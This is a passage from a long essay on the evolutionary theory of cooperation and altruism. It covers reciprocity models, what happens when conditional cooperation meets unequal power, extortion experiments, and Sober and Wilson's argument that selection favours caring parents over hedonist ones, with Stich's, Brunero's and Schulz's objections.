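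The donation game shows how lopsided the risks can be. Against a partner who plays tit for tat, giving earns 2 and keeping earns 3 if the encounter lasts one round, but giving earns 20 and keeping still earns 3 if it lasts ten. A player who thinks there is only a one in ten chance of a ten-round relationship can expect 3.8 from giving and 3 from keeping. On this view, people give in one-off experiments because, psychologically, they never fully accept that an encounter is one-off.

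Partner choice may also favour generosity and the punishment of cheats. People who can choose whom to hunt or trade with tend to prefer someone who shares fairly and stands up to cheats, so making a sacrifice to do either can bring better partners later. Someone with a reliable disposition to act this way might still do so in a laboratory where nobody can learn who they are.

The two sides disagree less about the experiments than about what counts as a net loss to the giver. An experimenter can ensure that a gift brings the giver nothing during the session, but can't measure whether the disposition behind it reduced our ancestors' lifetime fitness. If it didn't, the behaviour isn't altruistic in the evolutionary sense, though it may still be in the psychological sense, because someone whose instincts evolved for long relationships can give without thinking about the future.

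Strong reciprocity could be real and still have little to do with kindness. Fehr defines altruism by behaviour, as a costly act that benefits others economically. A person who pays to punish a free rider may benefit the rest of the group but want only to see the free rider suffer.

### Repetition and group competition together

The critics explain cooperation by repeated interaction, while Gintis explains it by some groups outlasting others. Efferson and colleagues tested both ideas with simulations and found that neither worked reliably alone.

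In their game, two players each have one unit. One sends any part of their unit to the other, who receives double that amount and can then send back any part of their own unit, which is also doubled. Players can therefore be partly generous, as in food sharing. A strategy consists of an opening transfer and a rule for answering transfers of each size. "Escalating" players answer with more than their partner sent, so two of them end up giving everything. "De-escalating" players answer with less, so two of them end up giving nothing. "Ambiguous" players answer small transfers with more and large ones with less.

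The simulated populations had 40 groups of 24 individuals. When pairs in the same group played 100 times and the groups didn't compete, escalating players often spread, but cooperation then collapsed. The condition on w is easily met, since the benefit is twice the cost and the relationship is long. But that condition compares tit for tat only with constant keeping, and ambiguous players follow neither strategy.

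The collapse began with players who had become too forgiving. When everyone opens by sending everything, smaller transfers don't come up, so selection hardly acts on how players would answer them, and that part of the strategy drifts. Suppose a forgiving player answers 0.7 with 0.9, and its ambiguous partner answers 0.9 with 0.7. In each interaction the ambiguous player gives 0.7 and receives 0.9, which doubles to 1.8, for a gain of 1.1. Two players who send everything gain only 1 each, so ambiguous players spread until de-escalating players displace them. Cooperation stayed low even when pairs played 1,000 times or when transfers quadrupled in value.

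Competition between groups was no more dependable. It produced cooperation only when relatively few individuals migrated, richer groups were very likely to win, and migrants moved before playing the game, which kept the gains from cooperation in the group that produced them.

When the simulations combined repetition with group competition, cooperation within groups evolved under a much wider range of conditions. Groups of escalating players grew richer and tended to win, which made up for their members' vulnerability to ambiguous players. This happened even though only about 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in strategies was between groups. The same individuals evolved to make low opening transfers to outsiders and to de-escalate with them.

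Efferson and colleagues also had adults play the game once, for money, in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. The players came from two horticultural groups, the Ngenika and the Perepka, who live about 30 kilometres apart and had no memory of hostilities with each other. Each player started with five kina, about half a high daily wage for casual work, and knew only which group their partner belonged to. Players who moved first sent more to members of their own group. Those who moved second escalated in response to their own group and de-escalated in response to the other group, as the combined model predicts.

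The match with the model is suggestive, but people could also learn to favour their own group from their culture. The simulations leave out partner choice, gossip and the punishment of individuals, since players meet at random and respond only to their partner's last transfer. Partner choice could still explain what repetition alone doesn't. But the results weaken the simpler claim that a long history of repeated encounters is enough to explain generosity to strangers. Efferson and colleagues add that clear cases of reciprocal altruism among animals are surprisingly rare.

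### The same strategy with different motives

Each strategy in these models is a rule that determines a player's next move from what it knows about its partner. As the primatologist de Waal (2008) points out, natural selection can act only on the effects of behaviour, not on the motivation behind it. A tit-for-tat player that stops caring about cheats and one that never cared about anyone leave the same number of offspring if they make the same moves at the same fitness cost. The condition w > c/b is the same for both.

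The mathematics of indirect reciprocity doesn't require a self-interested motive either. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023) describes people who, knowing that others are judging them, come to treat their reputation as a valuable commodity and help in order to receive help. Many people probably do think this way, but someone who helps out of kindness gets the same good reputation.

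Trivers thought selection had shaped several human emotions to regulate reciprocity, including anger at cheats, which he saw as the immediate motive for retaliation. Sympathy responds to how badly someone needs help, and gratitude to how much a favour was worth and how much the giver gave up. In the donation game, they direct help towards cases where b is large compared with c. Anger stops people from continuing to help someone who never repays them. Guilt leads a cheat to make amends, which can save a relationship worth far more than the cheat gained. With w = 9/10, for example, never helping a tit-for-tat partner earns 3, while always helping earns 20. Trivers also expected some people to fake these emotions, and others to become suspicious of such displays.

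If Trivers is right, selection for reciprocity could have produced some terminal concern. A person who feels sympathy for a sick neighbour may want the neighbour to recover for the neighbour's own sake. That concern would probably be conditional, since anger would tend to end it if the neighbour cheated. But sympathetic people may instead help in order to relieve their own distress, as Lincoln said he did with the piglets. Either motive would lead people to help those who need it most, so sympathy's usefulness in regulating exchange doesn't show which motive people have. A model could help to settle the question only if selection in the model acted on desires that sometimes lead to different behaviour.

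## What becomes of conditional cooperation when one party grows too strong

The strategies in the previous section work because each player can find out what its partner has done and can punish cheating. Philosophers asked what people would do without such checks long before anyone modeled the problem.

### The ring of Gyges and the weaker creatures

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon argues for a common view of where justice comes from because he wants Socrates to refute it. On this view, people would most like to wrong others and get away with it, and would least like to suffer wrongs they can't avenge. Most can't do the first and fear the second, so they settle for laws against wronging one another. Nobody strong enough to refuse this bargain would accept it.

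Glaucon supports this with the story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a gold ring that can make him invisible. Gyges uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king with her help and take the throne. Glaucon claims that a just man with such a ring would end up behaving like an unjust one. He adds that if somebody didn't use the ring, other people would praise him in front of one another, because they fear being wronged themselves, but privately think him an idiot.

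He then proposes a harder test, in which a just man has a reputation for injustice until he dies. A man who seems just receives honours and rewards, so nobody can tell whether he is just for their sake or for the sake of justice. This is an early version of the removal test. The ring takes away the penalty for cheating and the bad reputation the reward for honesty. A man who stayed just without either would have some other motive, though it might be devotion to a principle rather than concern for anybody.

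In *Of Justice* (1751), David Hume imagines a species of rational creatures living among humans, so much weaker in body and mind that they could never retaliate against mistreatment, though they would know it was happening. *Hume on Resentment* points out that these creatures can obey, give up their possessions and resent their position, but have no part in the conventions that create rights.

Hume thinks that the laws of humanity would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not restrain us. By justice he means mainly the rules of property and promises, which he believes have merit only because they are useful to society. The creatures would keep their belongings only as long as we allowed it, with "our compassion and kindness the only check" on what we did to them.

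His "justice" is close to what this report calls conditional cooperation, and his "humanity" is close to terminal concern. If selection has given the strong only conditional cooperation, the weaker creatures have no protection, because their only protection is whatever terminal concern the strong have for them. How the strong treat anyone in the creatures' position therefore depends on what selection has made the strong want.

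Hume is describing what we ought to do, however, and his own examples give little reason to expect that we will do it. He writes that Europeans thought themselves so superior to the "Indians" that they threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity" in treating them. He also gives animals as an example of the weaker creatures.

### When self-interest is enough

A small extension of the donation game shows how weak a self-interested agent's partner can be before the agent stops cooperating. Two players give to each other in every round, and w is again the chance of another round. The partner keeps giving b until it detects a defection, then stops for good. It may also be able to fine the agent an amount p. Let q be the chance that it detects any one defection.

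An agent that withholds its gift saves c. If nobody notices, the relationship continues as before. If the partner notices, the agent pays the fine and loses b − c in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is w/(1 − w), so an agent that cares only about its own payoff cooperates when

c ≤ q × [p + w(b − c)/(1 − w)].

When detection is certain and there is no fine, this condition reduces to c ≤ wb, the tit-for-tat condition. The table applies the full condition to partners of different strength, with c = 1 and w = 0.8.

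| Help the partner gives (b) | Fine it can impose (p) | Loss if it detects a defection | Chance of detection needed for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 0.125 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.4 | None is high enough |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1.4 | About 0.71 |

A useful partner can miss seven defections in eight and still be worth cooperating with, because the agent has so much to lose if it is caught. If w rises to 0.99, the partner needs to detect only about one defection in 200. A self-interested agent would therefore need a very reliable ring of invisibility before it would risk a long and profitable relationship by using it.

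The second partner gives the agent only slightly more than the agent gives up. Watching the agent constantly doesn't help this partner, because the agent loses less by losing the friendship than by giving one gift. A fine restores cooperation only if the partner detects most defections, and Hume's creatures can't impose fines.

In this calculation, b gives the stronger party a reason to treat its partner well only if the partner can withdraw it. Hume's creatures might produce a great deal that their masters want, but the masters can take it by force, so they lose nothing by treating the creatures badly.

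Like the fearful sharer, the agent acts on its own estimates of q, p and b, which may be out of date. It may therefore keep cooperating until it discovers that it no longer needs to, as Gyges behaved like any other shepherd until he had tested his ring.

### What terminal concern adds

Suppose an agent puts weight a on its partner's payoff, where 0 means it doesn't care about the partner at all and 1 means it values the partner's gains as much as its own. If the agent can give the partner 3 by giving up 1 itself, it will do so when 3a > 1, or a > 1/3. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with a in place of relatedness. It doesn't contain q, p or w, so the agent will give even if the partner can't see the agent, repay it or ever meet it again.

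A smaller weight still helps. An agent with a = 0.2 values the gift at 0.6, so the expected fine has to make up only the other 0.4. In a single meeting, a 40 per cent chance of a fine of 1 would be enough, while an agent without concern would cooperate only if it was certain to be fined for refusing.

Even an agent with terminal concern for its partner may stop helping if it has to give up too much. Suppose the same gift now requires the agent to give up 10, perhaps because the partner lives on land that the agent could put to a very profitable use. The agent would then help only if it valued the partner's gains more than three times as much as its own. An agent with a = 1/2 would have helped in secret before, but won't now. Its concern is still terminal, but the agent cares more about what it would lose. Greater power can also reduce the sacrifice. If the agent gives up only 0.1, any weight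 above 1/30 is enough.

### Cooperators who lack an opportunity

The calculation so far takes the agents' motives as given. *The problem of opportunity* (Goodman 2023) examines what happens over many generations if some agents cheat only when they can get away with it. Goodman simulated populations of 100 agents that met in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs changed their chances of reproducing. Mutual cooperation raised an agent's chance by 0.1, and cheating a cooperator raised it by 0.2. Punishment lowered the defector's chance by 0.4 and the punisher's by 0.1.

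In his first model, cooperators always recognise defectors, refuse to cooperate with them and punish them. The second adds mimics, which pretend to be cooperators. Each agent has a score for mimicry and another for sensitivity to it. A mimic cheats if its mimicry is more than twice its partner's sensitivity and otherwise cooperates. In the third model, some mimics discover a way of cheating that nobody can detect, so nobody punishes it. These mimics can cheat if their mimicry is merely greater than their partner's sensitivity, and they also punish other defectors, as cooperators do.

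| Model | Share of acts that were cooperative | Make-up of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators recognise all defectors | Nearly 100% | Nearly all cooperators |
| Mimics can fool some partners | 82% (median) | Usually more defectors than cooperators |
| Some mimics can cheat undetected | 60% (median) | For long periods, nearly all agents disposed to defect |

In the third model, most acts were cooperative, although almost every agent would have defected given the chance. Anyone who counted only cooperative acts would badly overestimate the number of cooperators. The agents cooperated because they kept meeting partners they couldn't fool. If those partners had suddenly become less perceptive, much of the cooperation would have disappeared.

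Goodman's simulations show that opportunists can take over without cooperation collapsing, so the takeover could go unnoticed. They don't show that opportunists are common in nature, because he wrote the opportunism into the mimics' rules. He also left out reputation, memory and partner choice, all of which might expose a mimic. He expects that hidden cheating would still evolve in some form if he included them, but he hasn't tested this.

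Goodman thinks language gives people some of the magic ring's protection, since a person who can explain away a broken promise may escape punishment for it. He cites studies in which people detected faked social signals, such as laughter, about two-thirds of the time. If they caught cheats equally often, only a fine of at least 1.5 times the cost of cooperating would deter a self-interested stranger from cheating in a single meeting. His later book, *Invisible Rivals* (2025), also discusses hidden competition.

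### Rare temptations

An agent may also benefit from cheating in full view if the prize is large enough. The economist Robert Frank used the term "golden opportunity" for a chance to cheat with little risk of detection. Albert and Rusch (2013), in *Indirect Reciprocity, Golden Opportunities for Defection, and Inclusive Reputation*, extend the term to any situation in which an agent benefits from defecting even though everyone else is a conditional cooperator.

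In their first simulation, each player plays two games in its life, with different partners. Every player starts with a good reputation and permanently loses it by defecting against a partner with a good reputation. Each player gets 12 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 15 and the cooperator gets 1. About a third of the time, the stakes are four times as high. Opportunists cooperate with reputable partners at ordinary stakes and defect at high ones.

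Ignoring occasional mistakes, a conditional cooperator among others of its kind averages 47.8 over its two games. A constant defector earns only 41.8, because it gets one good result and then has a bad reputation, but an opportunist earns 50.4. In the simulations, constant defectors couldn't displace conditional cooperators on their own. When opportunists were also present, the opportunists displaced the cooperators, and constant defectors then displaced the opportunists. Once opportunists are common, high-stakes games end in mutual defection and many players have lost their good reputations, so a good reputation is no longer worth much.

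Opportunists can spread even when high stakes are rare. Albert and Rusch ran another simulation with ten games per lifetime and stakes that were usually low but occasionally very high. The first opportunists defected only when the stakes were at least seven times the minimum, which happened in about one game in fifty, and they still spread. Those that defected at slightly lower stakes did even better because they defected before the others, so the threshold gradually fell until hardly anyone cooperated. This outcome depended on the payoffs and error rates that Albert and Rusch chose, so the simulation shows only that cooperation can collapse this way.

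A record of good conduct at ordinary stakes therefore doesn't show what an agent will do when it has much more to gain. Terminal concern would be steadier. In the first simulation, cheating a cooperator gains a player 3 and reduces the victim's payoff by 11. When the stakes quadruple, the gain is 12 and the harm 44. An agent that puts a weight above 3/11 on its partner's payoff would refuse to cheat in both cases, because the harm grows in step with the gain. But such agents would have earned 47.8, the same as the conditional cooperators, and opportunists would have out-reproduced them too.

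### Games between unequal players

Most models of reciprocity assume that players can help and hurt each other equally. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, dropped this assumption. In their game, each player gets an income in every round and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. Each contribution grows by a factor that depends on who made it, and all players then share the pot equally.

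Suppose there are two players and every contribution grows by a factor of 1.6. A player who contributes 1 gets 0.8 back, so contributing costs 0.2 and gives the other player 0.8. Let the richer player's income be R and the poorer player's be P. If each stops contributing for good once the other has failed to, the richer player will contribute everything only if

0.2R ≤ w × 0.8P,

or R ≤ 4wP. This is the earlier condition with certain detection and no fine. With w = 0.8, cooperation can survive until one player is 3.2 times as rich as the other. Beyond that, the poorer player's entire contribution is too small a thing to lose. Hauser and colleagues proved that full cooperation is never stable if one player has nearly all the income, and it didn't evolve in their simulations either.

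Moderate income inequality can help sustain cooperation when players also differ in productivity. If one player's contributions are multiplied by 1.9 and the other's by 1.3, the first loses only 0.05 on each unit it contributes, while the second loses 0.35. The less productive player therefore has more reason to cheat. With a smaller share of the income, it has less to withhold, and its partner has more to withdraw if it cheats. In this case, cooperation is most stable when the more productive player has about 2.2 times the other's income.

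Hauser and colleagues tested this with people online. When the more productive player also had the larger income, most of the richer players matched the share of income their partner gave, although this could mean giving three times as much. When the less productive player was richer, many of the richer players matched only the amount their partner gave, and cooperation soon broke down.

Hübner, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*, extended the analysis to groups of any size and found that the distribution of income that makes a group richest is more unequal than the one that makes its cooperation hardest to break. A group that keeps giving more to its most productive member will gain for a while, but it also loses some of its power to keep that member cooperating.

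### Extortion

A strong player can cooperate just enough to make it worth the other's while to always cooperate. In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies for doing this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, known as extortion strategies. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) explain in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* that the extortioner looks only at the previous round and cooperates with a probability that depends on what both players did. By choosing the right probabilities, it can fix the relationship between its own average payoff and its partner's.

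Suppose two players each get 30 cents a round if both cooperate and 10 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 cents and the cooperator nothing. An extortioner can ensure that its average gain above 10 cents is three times its partner's. One such strategy never cooperates after its partner has defected. After its partner has cooperated, it cooperates 69 per cent of the time if it also cooperated and 54 per cent if it defected. A partner that always cooperates then gets about 19 cents a round, and the extortioner about 37. The partner would get only 10 by always defecting, so it does best by always cooperating.

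The extortioner is a conditional cooperator, and an observer might mistake it for an unreliable version of tit for tat. It uses its conditions to discipline its partner while keeping most of the gains. So when power is unequal, cooperation can continue and even increase while the terms get steadily worse for the weaker side.

Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, looked for this among biology students in Germany. In each group, one player played a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of two others for 60 rounds, with the payoffs just given. In some groups, every ten rounds, this central player could also replace one of the two with a third person, who had been sitting out and earning nothing. The weaker players couldn't replace anyone, and though they could still respond to defection by defecting, they risked losing their place.

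The researchers counted a central player as an extortioner if they cooperated clearly less than their partners but still let the partners earn more by cooperating. Only 1 of the 17 central players who couldn't replace partners was an extortioner, compared with 13 of the 29 who could. These 13 cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds and their partners in 59 per cent. They earned 27.1 cents per game and their partners 16.1. When central players could replace partners but didn't extort them, both sides averaged 22.1 cents. A few partners resisted an extortioner, who soon replaced most of them.

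So 16 of the 29 didn't exploit their advantage, even though most central players said afterwards that they knew they had one. Some of them may have cared about their partners or about fairness. Others may have failed to see how to profit from their position, or thought it safer to keep willing partners. The experiment wasn't set up to tell these explanations apart. It does show that people who had similar backgrounds and played the same game treated their partners differently once they could replace them.

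The power to punish has a similar effect. *Peer effects on compliance with extortive requests* describes an earlier experiment in which one player could demand money from another in each round and punish a refusal. The stronger players punished more often and more severely as they gained experience, and most of the weaker ones paid. In theory, self-interested players in this game never punish, so nobody has a reason to pay.

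### Whether the strong still need others

These results may exaggerate the danger, because few agents are strong enough to need nobody. An extortioner needs a partner who gives in, and people often refuse. In the 2014 experiment, 60 students each played 60 rounds against a computer program without knowing what their opponent was. Extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, but generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than extortionate ones. People cooperated with the generous programs 68 per cent of the time and with the extortionate ones only 34 per cent, although the financial incentive to cooperate was similar.

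Their refusals worked because they hurt the extortioner more than the person refusing. Against the harsher program, a person who cooperated ten percentage points less often lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9. A partner who has little to offer, or whom the strong party can replace, can't do this kind of harm. People also refuse less in some circumstances. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion earned more than generosity in longer games when people knew they were playing a computer. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) used human extortioners and offered a bonus to whichever player finished ahead. The extortioners held out against their partners' resistance, and the partners gave in.

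D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that players who tried to extort succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In other games, trying to extort ended cooperation. An agent that understood this would extort from some partners and deal fairly with others, depending on what each could do in return.

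The strong may also be watched by their equals. Albert and Rusch found that conditional cooperation survived their golden opportunities if children inherited their parents' reputations. An opportunist could profit once, but its descendants would inherit a bad reputation. They suggest that this is why people in so many cultures ask about a stranger's family, and why keeping bad company can ruin a reputation. However, the children of honest people sometimes suffer for an accident or a false report. The remedy also works only if somebody sees the offence and the offender's descendants or associates will need partners.

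Reputation protects the weak only if the offender's equals both see the mistreatment and hold it against the offender. Under stern-judging, the norm described earlier, a person who refuses to help someone with a bad reputation gains a good reputation. If the strong all regard the weak as bad, they can mistreat them and think better of one another for it. Equals may still avoid an agent that abuses the weak for fear of being treated the same way, but they have little reason to fear this if it has only abused those who can't retaliate and they still can.

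Hume saw that the strong don't always act together. Men, he wrote, are physically strong enough, when united, to keep women in slavery, and in many nations they had denied women all property. Yet women could commonly "break the confederacy" by influencing individual men. The Europeans in his other example had no such ties to the people they conquered, and they dropped the restraints of justice toward those people while still observing them among themselves.

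Finally, the strong might protect the weak because they could become weak themselves. Glaucon describes a bargain based on this fear, in which people give up the chance to do wrong so as not to suffer it. This reason is weaker for an agent that expects to stay strong, and it doesn't apply to one that is certain it will.

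## The argument that selection favours caring over calculating

A human infant, like Hume's weaker creatures, can't punish those who treat it badly. It also can't report a parent's neglect, and it won't repay care for many years, if ever. Parents usually look after it anyway. Selection favours this because a parent whose children all die leaves no descendants, but that doesn't show whether parents want their children's welfare for its own sake. In *Unto Others*, Sober and Wilson argue that selection probably did give parents this terminal desire, because parents who wanted only their own pleasure would have been less dependable.

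### The argument from reliability

Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, sets this argument out in detail before rejecting it. It concerns parental care, which usually raises a parent's own fitness, so it doesn't depend on whether evolutionary altruism exists. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Human children need years of help to survive, so selection has shaped whatever leads parents to provide it.
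2. In humans, that includes a desire for the child to do well.
3. The desire could be terminal, it could be instrumental to the parent's own pleasure, or parents could have both kinds of motive.
4. Selection favours the design that produces help most reliably, provided that the design was available and costs no more than the alternatives.
5. A terminal desire was as available as an instrumental one, costs no more and is more reliable. Having both motives is more reliable still.

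If all five steps hold, human parents probably want their children to do well at least partly for the children's own sake. Sober and Wilson call their case provisional.

A design was available if some members of an ancestral population had it, since selection can spread only variants that already exist. A design also takes energy and other resources to build and run. Sober and Wilson see no reason to think that terminal concern was less available than hedonism or needed more resources, so the choice between them depends on reliability. Pain and reward are far older than human parents, which might have made hedonist care easier to evolve. But hedonist parents also need beliefs about their own feelings and what relieves them, which many animals may lack.

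Sober and Wilson argue against hedonism here because they think it is the hardest form of egoism to refute. Parents who wanted only money or fame would have little reason to get up at night for a crying baby, but hedonist parents have a reason whenever the crying upsets them.

Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*, defines three competing designs for parents. Hedonist parents do whatever they believe will bring them the most pleasure and the least pain. Altruist parents do whatever they believe will do most for their children's welfare. Pluralist parents have both motives.

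An altruist parent only has to notice that the child needs help to start looking for a way to help. In the version of hedonism that Sober and Wilson discuss most, the child's need must also make the parents feel bad, and they must know that they feel bad and why, and believe that helping will make the feeling stop. The distress must also be strong enough to compete with everything else they might enjoy, such as, in Sober and Wilson's examples, eating chocolate ice cream or having their temples massaged.

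Experience can also break the link between distress and helping. Parents who help their child only to relieve their own distress, and feel no better afterward, may conclude that helping doesn't relieve it. They then have no reason to help again. Altruistic parents who feel no better still want the child to be well.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers here are invented to illustrate the argument. Suppose all parents notice when their child needs help. In hedonist parents, the child's need causes enough distress on 95 per cent of occasions, and on 95 per cent of those they believe that helping will relieve it, so they help on 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent, of occasions. In altruist parents, noticing the need directly produces a desire to help, which is strong enough on 95 per cent of occasions. Pluralist parents, who have both motives, fail to help only when both routes fail,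 which happens on 0.05 × 0.0975, or about 0.5 per cent, of occasions.

Suppose also that a child needs help 100 times while growing up, and that each time nobody helps, it has a 1 per cent chance of dying.

| Parents | Occasions on which they help | Children who survive |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonist | 90.25% | 90.7% |
| Altruist | 95% | 95.1% |
| Pluralist | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Selection would favour pluralists over altruists here unless the second motive reduced their offspring by more than about 4.4 per cent. This advantage depends on the two routes failing independently. If both fail whenever the parents are asleep, a second motive doesn't help then. Sober and Wilson also allow that the two motives might interfere with each other.

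The table treats each failure as independent, but parents who stop believing that helping relieves their distress may never regain that belief. If they have a 1 per cent chance of losing it each year, 14 per cent of them will have lost it by the time the child is fifteen.

### Whether distress is a good enough signal

Stich doubts that distress is as unreliable as the argument requires. Emotions motivate other urgent behaviour. Selection could have given animals a terminal desire to protect themselves whenever they believe they are in danger, with no feeling in between, but it gave them fear. Fear must also be proportionate to the danger, since someone running from a tiger must fear it much more than stubbing a toe. If selection could calibrate fear this way, it could presumably make a child's need distressing enough to prompt help.

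Altruist parents face a similar problem. If they followed their rule to the letter, they would eat only to stay fit for childcare. Real altruists have other terminal desires, so selection must ensure that the desire to help the child usually outweighs them, as the philosopher Edouard Machery pointed out to Stich. In the example, if distress and the belief about relieving it each worked 99 per cent of the time, hedonists would help 98 per cent of the time and beat the altruists. An extra step makes a design less reliable only if the steps are about equally dependable.

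But the comparison with fear doesn't clearly favour hedonism. Someone running from a tiger wants to get away from it, and probably isn't reasoning that running will relieve the fear. Similarly, a parent's distress might cause a desire for the child to be safe, without any belief about what will make the parent feel better. Piccinini and Schulz think empathy can produce a terminal desire to help in this way. If the helper then feels better, that is a by-product. So even a very reliable link between a child's need and a parent's distress would leave open what the parent ultimately wants.

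Stich also questions the case for having both motives. Backup systems require resources, and both machines and organisms often lack them. Sober and Wilson mention the space shuttle as a machine with backups, but it lacked one that *Columbia* needed, and people have only one heart and one liver. Whether a second motive is worth having depends on the resources it requires, which Sober and Wilson do not estimate.

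### Beliefs that experience can't change

Stich is more impressed by the danger that experience will undermine the hedonist's motive. He grants that one disappointment need not be enough, since parents who feel no better after helping might conclude only that they chose the wrong way to help. But their belief that helping relieves their own distress is an ordinary belief about the world, and bad evidence or a strange theory could overturn it. Hedonist parents who lost that belief would help their child only by accident. Stich calls this a powerful and original argument for terminal concern.

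He answers that the belief might be one of the belief-like states, which he calls "sub-doxastic", that reasoning can hardly change. The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers hold that speakers follow grammatical rules of this kind. A speaker may have mistaken opinions about the rules and still talk normally. The psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke likewise propose that children are born with assumptions about objects and numbers that still affect their performance in experiments after they have learned better theories. If selection had fixed the link between helping and relief in the same way, disappointment could not break it, and the hedonists in the example would help as often as the altruists.

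The parents' desire to help would still be instrumental. Stich doesn't claim that real parents are like this, only that selection for reliable care gives no reason to think they aren't.

A fixed belief that helping brings relief may not be enough, however, because hedonist parents could still learn that leaving the house or taking a drug brings relief with less effort. Stich also describes hedonists who help because they expect to feel bad later if they don't. A fixed belief to that effect would keep them from walking away, unless they had a pill they trusted to prevent guilt. Selection might not have eliminated such parents if their ancestors never had such an alternative. The more ways an agent can find to change its own feelings, the more it matters whether it wants the child to be well or only wants the distress to stop.

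### Brunero's objection

Brunero attacks the inference from evolution to motive more directly. He imagines a design, EGO-ALT, in which parents follow exactly the altruist's rule but have the desire behind it only because it brings them internal rewards, such as a warm feeling or freedom from guilt. Because selection acts on what organisms do, and these parents do the same things as altruists, he concludes that the two designs are equally likely to have evolved.

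Sober and Wilson could reply that a creature that cares about others and one that seeks internal rewards would sometimes behave differently, for instance when the rewards fail. Brunero answers that psychologists could then detect the difference in experiments. Sober and Wilson had turned to evolution because they thought the usual psychological experiments couldn't settle the dispute, since defenders of egoism could always suggest another internal reward.

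Selection can act on smaller differences than this answer implies. If one inherited type of parent leaves 1 per cent more surviving offspring than another, it can grow from 1 per cent of a population to 99 per cent in about 920 generations. A psychologist would need more than 6,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between helping rates of 95 and 96 per cent. But Brunero is right that selection can't have favoured one design over another if they never differed in what they did while they were evolving. This holds even if they would behave very differently in circumstances that none of their ancestors met.

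Brunero's second argument may help Sober and Wilson's conclusion more than it hurts their reasoning. He distinguishes wanting something as a means to an end from having a desire that happens to bring about that end. Alice wants her father to be healthy because she believes it will make her mother happy, so her desire is instrumental. Barry also wants his father to be healthy, and wanting this gives him a warm feeling, but he needn't believe the two are connected. According to Brunero, the warm feeling doesn't show that Barry's desire is instrumental, because the feeling doesn't guide him.

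Sober and Wilson compare people who help for internal rewards with a heroin addict who can get the drug only by helping others. Brunero thinks the comparison fails because the addict knows what his help is for and Barry doesn't. An egoist might reply that Barry also wants to keep caring about his father because caring feels good. Brunero objects that Sober and Wilson's definitions count any desire about one's own desires as self-directed, so even a person who wanted to become more altruistic would count as an egoist.

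EGO-ALT could therefore describe two kinds of parent. If they help because they believe it will make them feel better, they are hedonists, and would be as reliable as altruists only if their beliefs were fixed. If the rewards only maintain their desire to help, they have terminal concern of the kind that Garson's reinforcement hedonism allows. Such concern can fade, so these altruist parents would share some of the hedonist's weakness.

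### The cost of deciding

Sober and Wilson thought that terminal concern and hedonism take about the same resources to run. In *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither?*, the philosopher Armin Schulz (2013) grants that the two designs can produce the same behaviour equally reliably, but argues that selection favours terminal concern because a hedonistic design that relies on fixed beliefs wouldn't last.

Suppose a toddler is crying and might be hungry, cold or frightened. Altruist parents have to work out what is wrong and what to do about it. Hedonist parents also have to work out whether helping is the best way to make themselves feel better. If they have a fixed belief that it always is, this extra step gains them nothing. According to Schulz, reasoning from beliefs and desires is worth having when it simplifies complex decisions in ways that reflexes can't. He therefore expects hedonism with fixed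 beliefs to be a temporary stage, after which organisms evolve either to want the other's welfare directly or to help by reflex.

Schulz (2016), in *Altruism, egoism, or neither*, develops this into a more general argument about the time and effort of deciding. Helpers who don't reason from their own advantage can often decide more quickly how to help, and with less concentration and attention. A slow decision can be harmful, for example if a child is about to fall into a fire.

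The strength of this pressure depends on how much time and attention the extra step takes. It may take hardly any if parents apply the fixed belief as automatically as speakers apply grammar. Altruist parents also have to weigh the child's needs against their other desires, which slows them down too. Selection can favour caring for this reason only if it saves some time or attention, though a small saving is enough.

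Selection pressure against egoism doesn't always lead to altruism. Schulz thinks it can also produce reflex-driven helpers, which he calls "reciprocation-focused behaviorist helpers". These presumably respond to whether others return favours, without wanting anything for those others. Trivers makes a related complaint in his *Review of Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson's "Unto Others"*. If you throw yourself in front of a car to save your child, he writes, it is hard to see how you are choosing the more pleasant option, and far-fetched to say that you are avoiding years of guilt. But he also thinks it hopeless to build a psychology out of beliefs and desires, and would start instead from specialised mental modules that direct behaviour without any single overall rule. Someone could therefore accept his point about the car and still doubt that any desire caused the jump.

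Piccinini and Schulz derive predictions from the argument about the burden of calculating. Whether helping benefits an organism depends on kinship, the chance that the help will be returned, punishment and other things that the organism can seldom calculate, so selection must favour shortcuts. They predict that different shortcuts will evolve in different circumstances.

| Circumstances | Favoured design | Example |
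|---|---|---|
| A rigid response works well enough | Reflex or other automatic response | Much of the helping by social insects |
| Helping reliably pays, but the right way to help varies | Inborn terminal desire to help | Caring for needy children, other close kin or a mate |
| Whether helping pays depends on social conditions that are stable within a lifetime | Learned terminal desire to help | Soldiers looking after their comrades |
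| Whether helping pays varies from case to case, and the helper can tell | Calculation of one's own advantage | A favour for someone who is bound to return it |

They also argue that calculation would work badly among kin even if it took no effort. Helping a sister's children can raise a woman's inclusive fitness while reducing her own reproduction. If she enjoys only what increases her own reproductive success, a hedonist calculation will lead her not to help.

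### From children to unrelated partners

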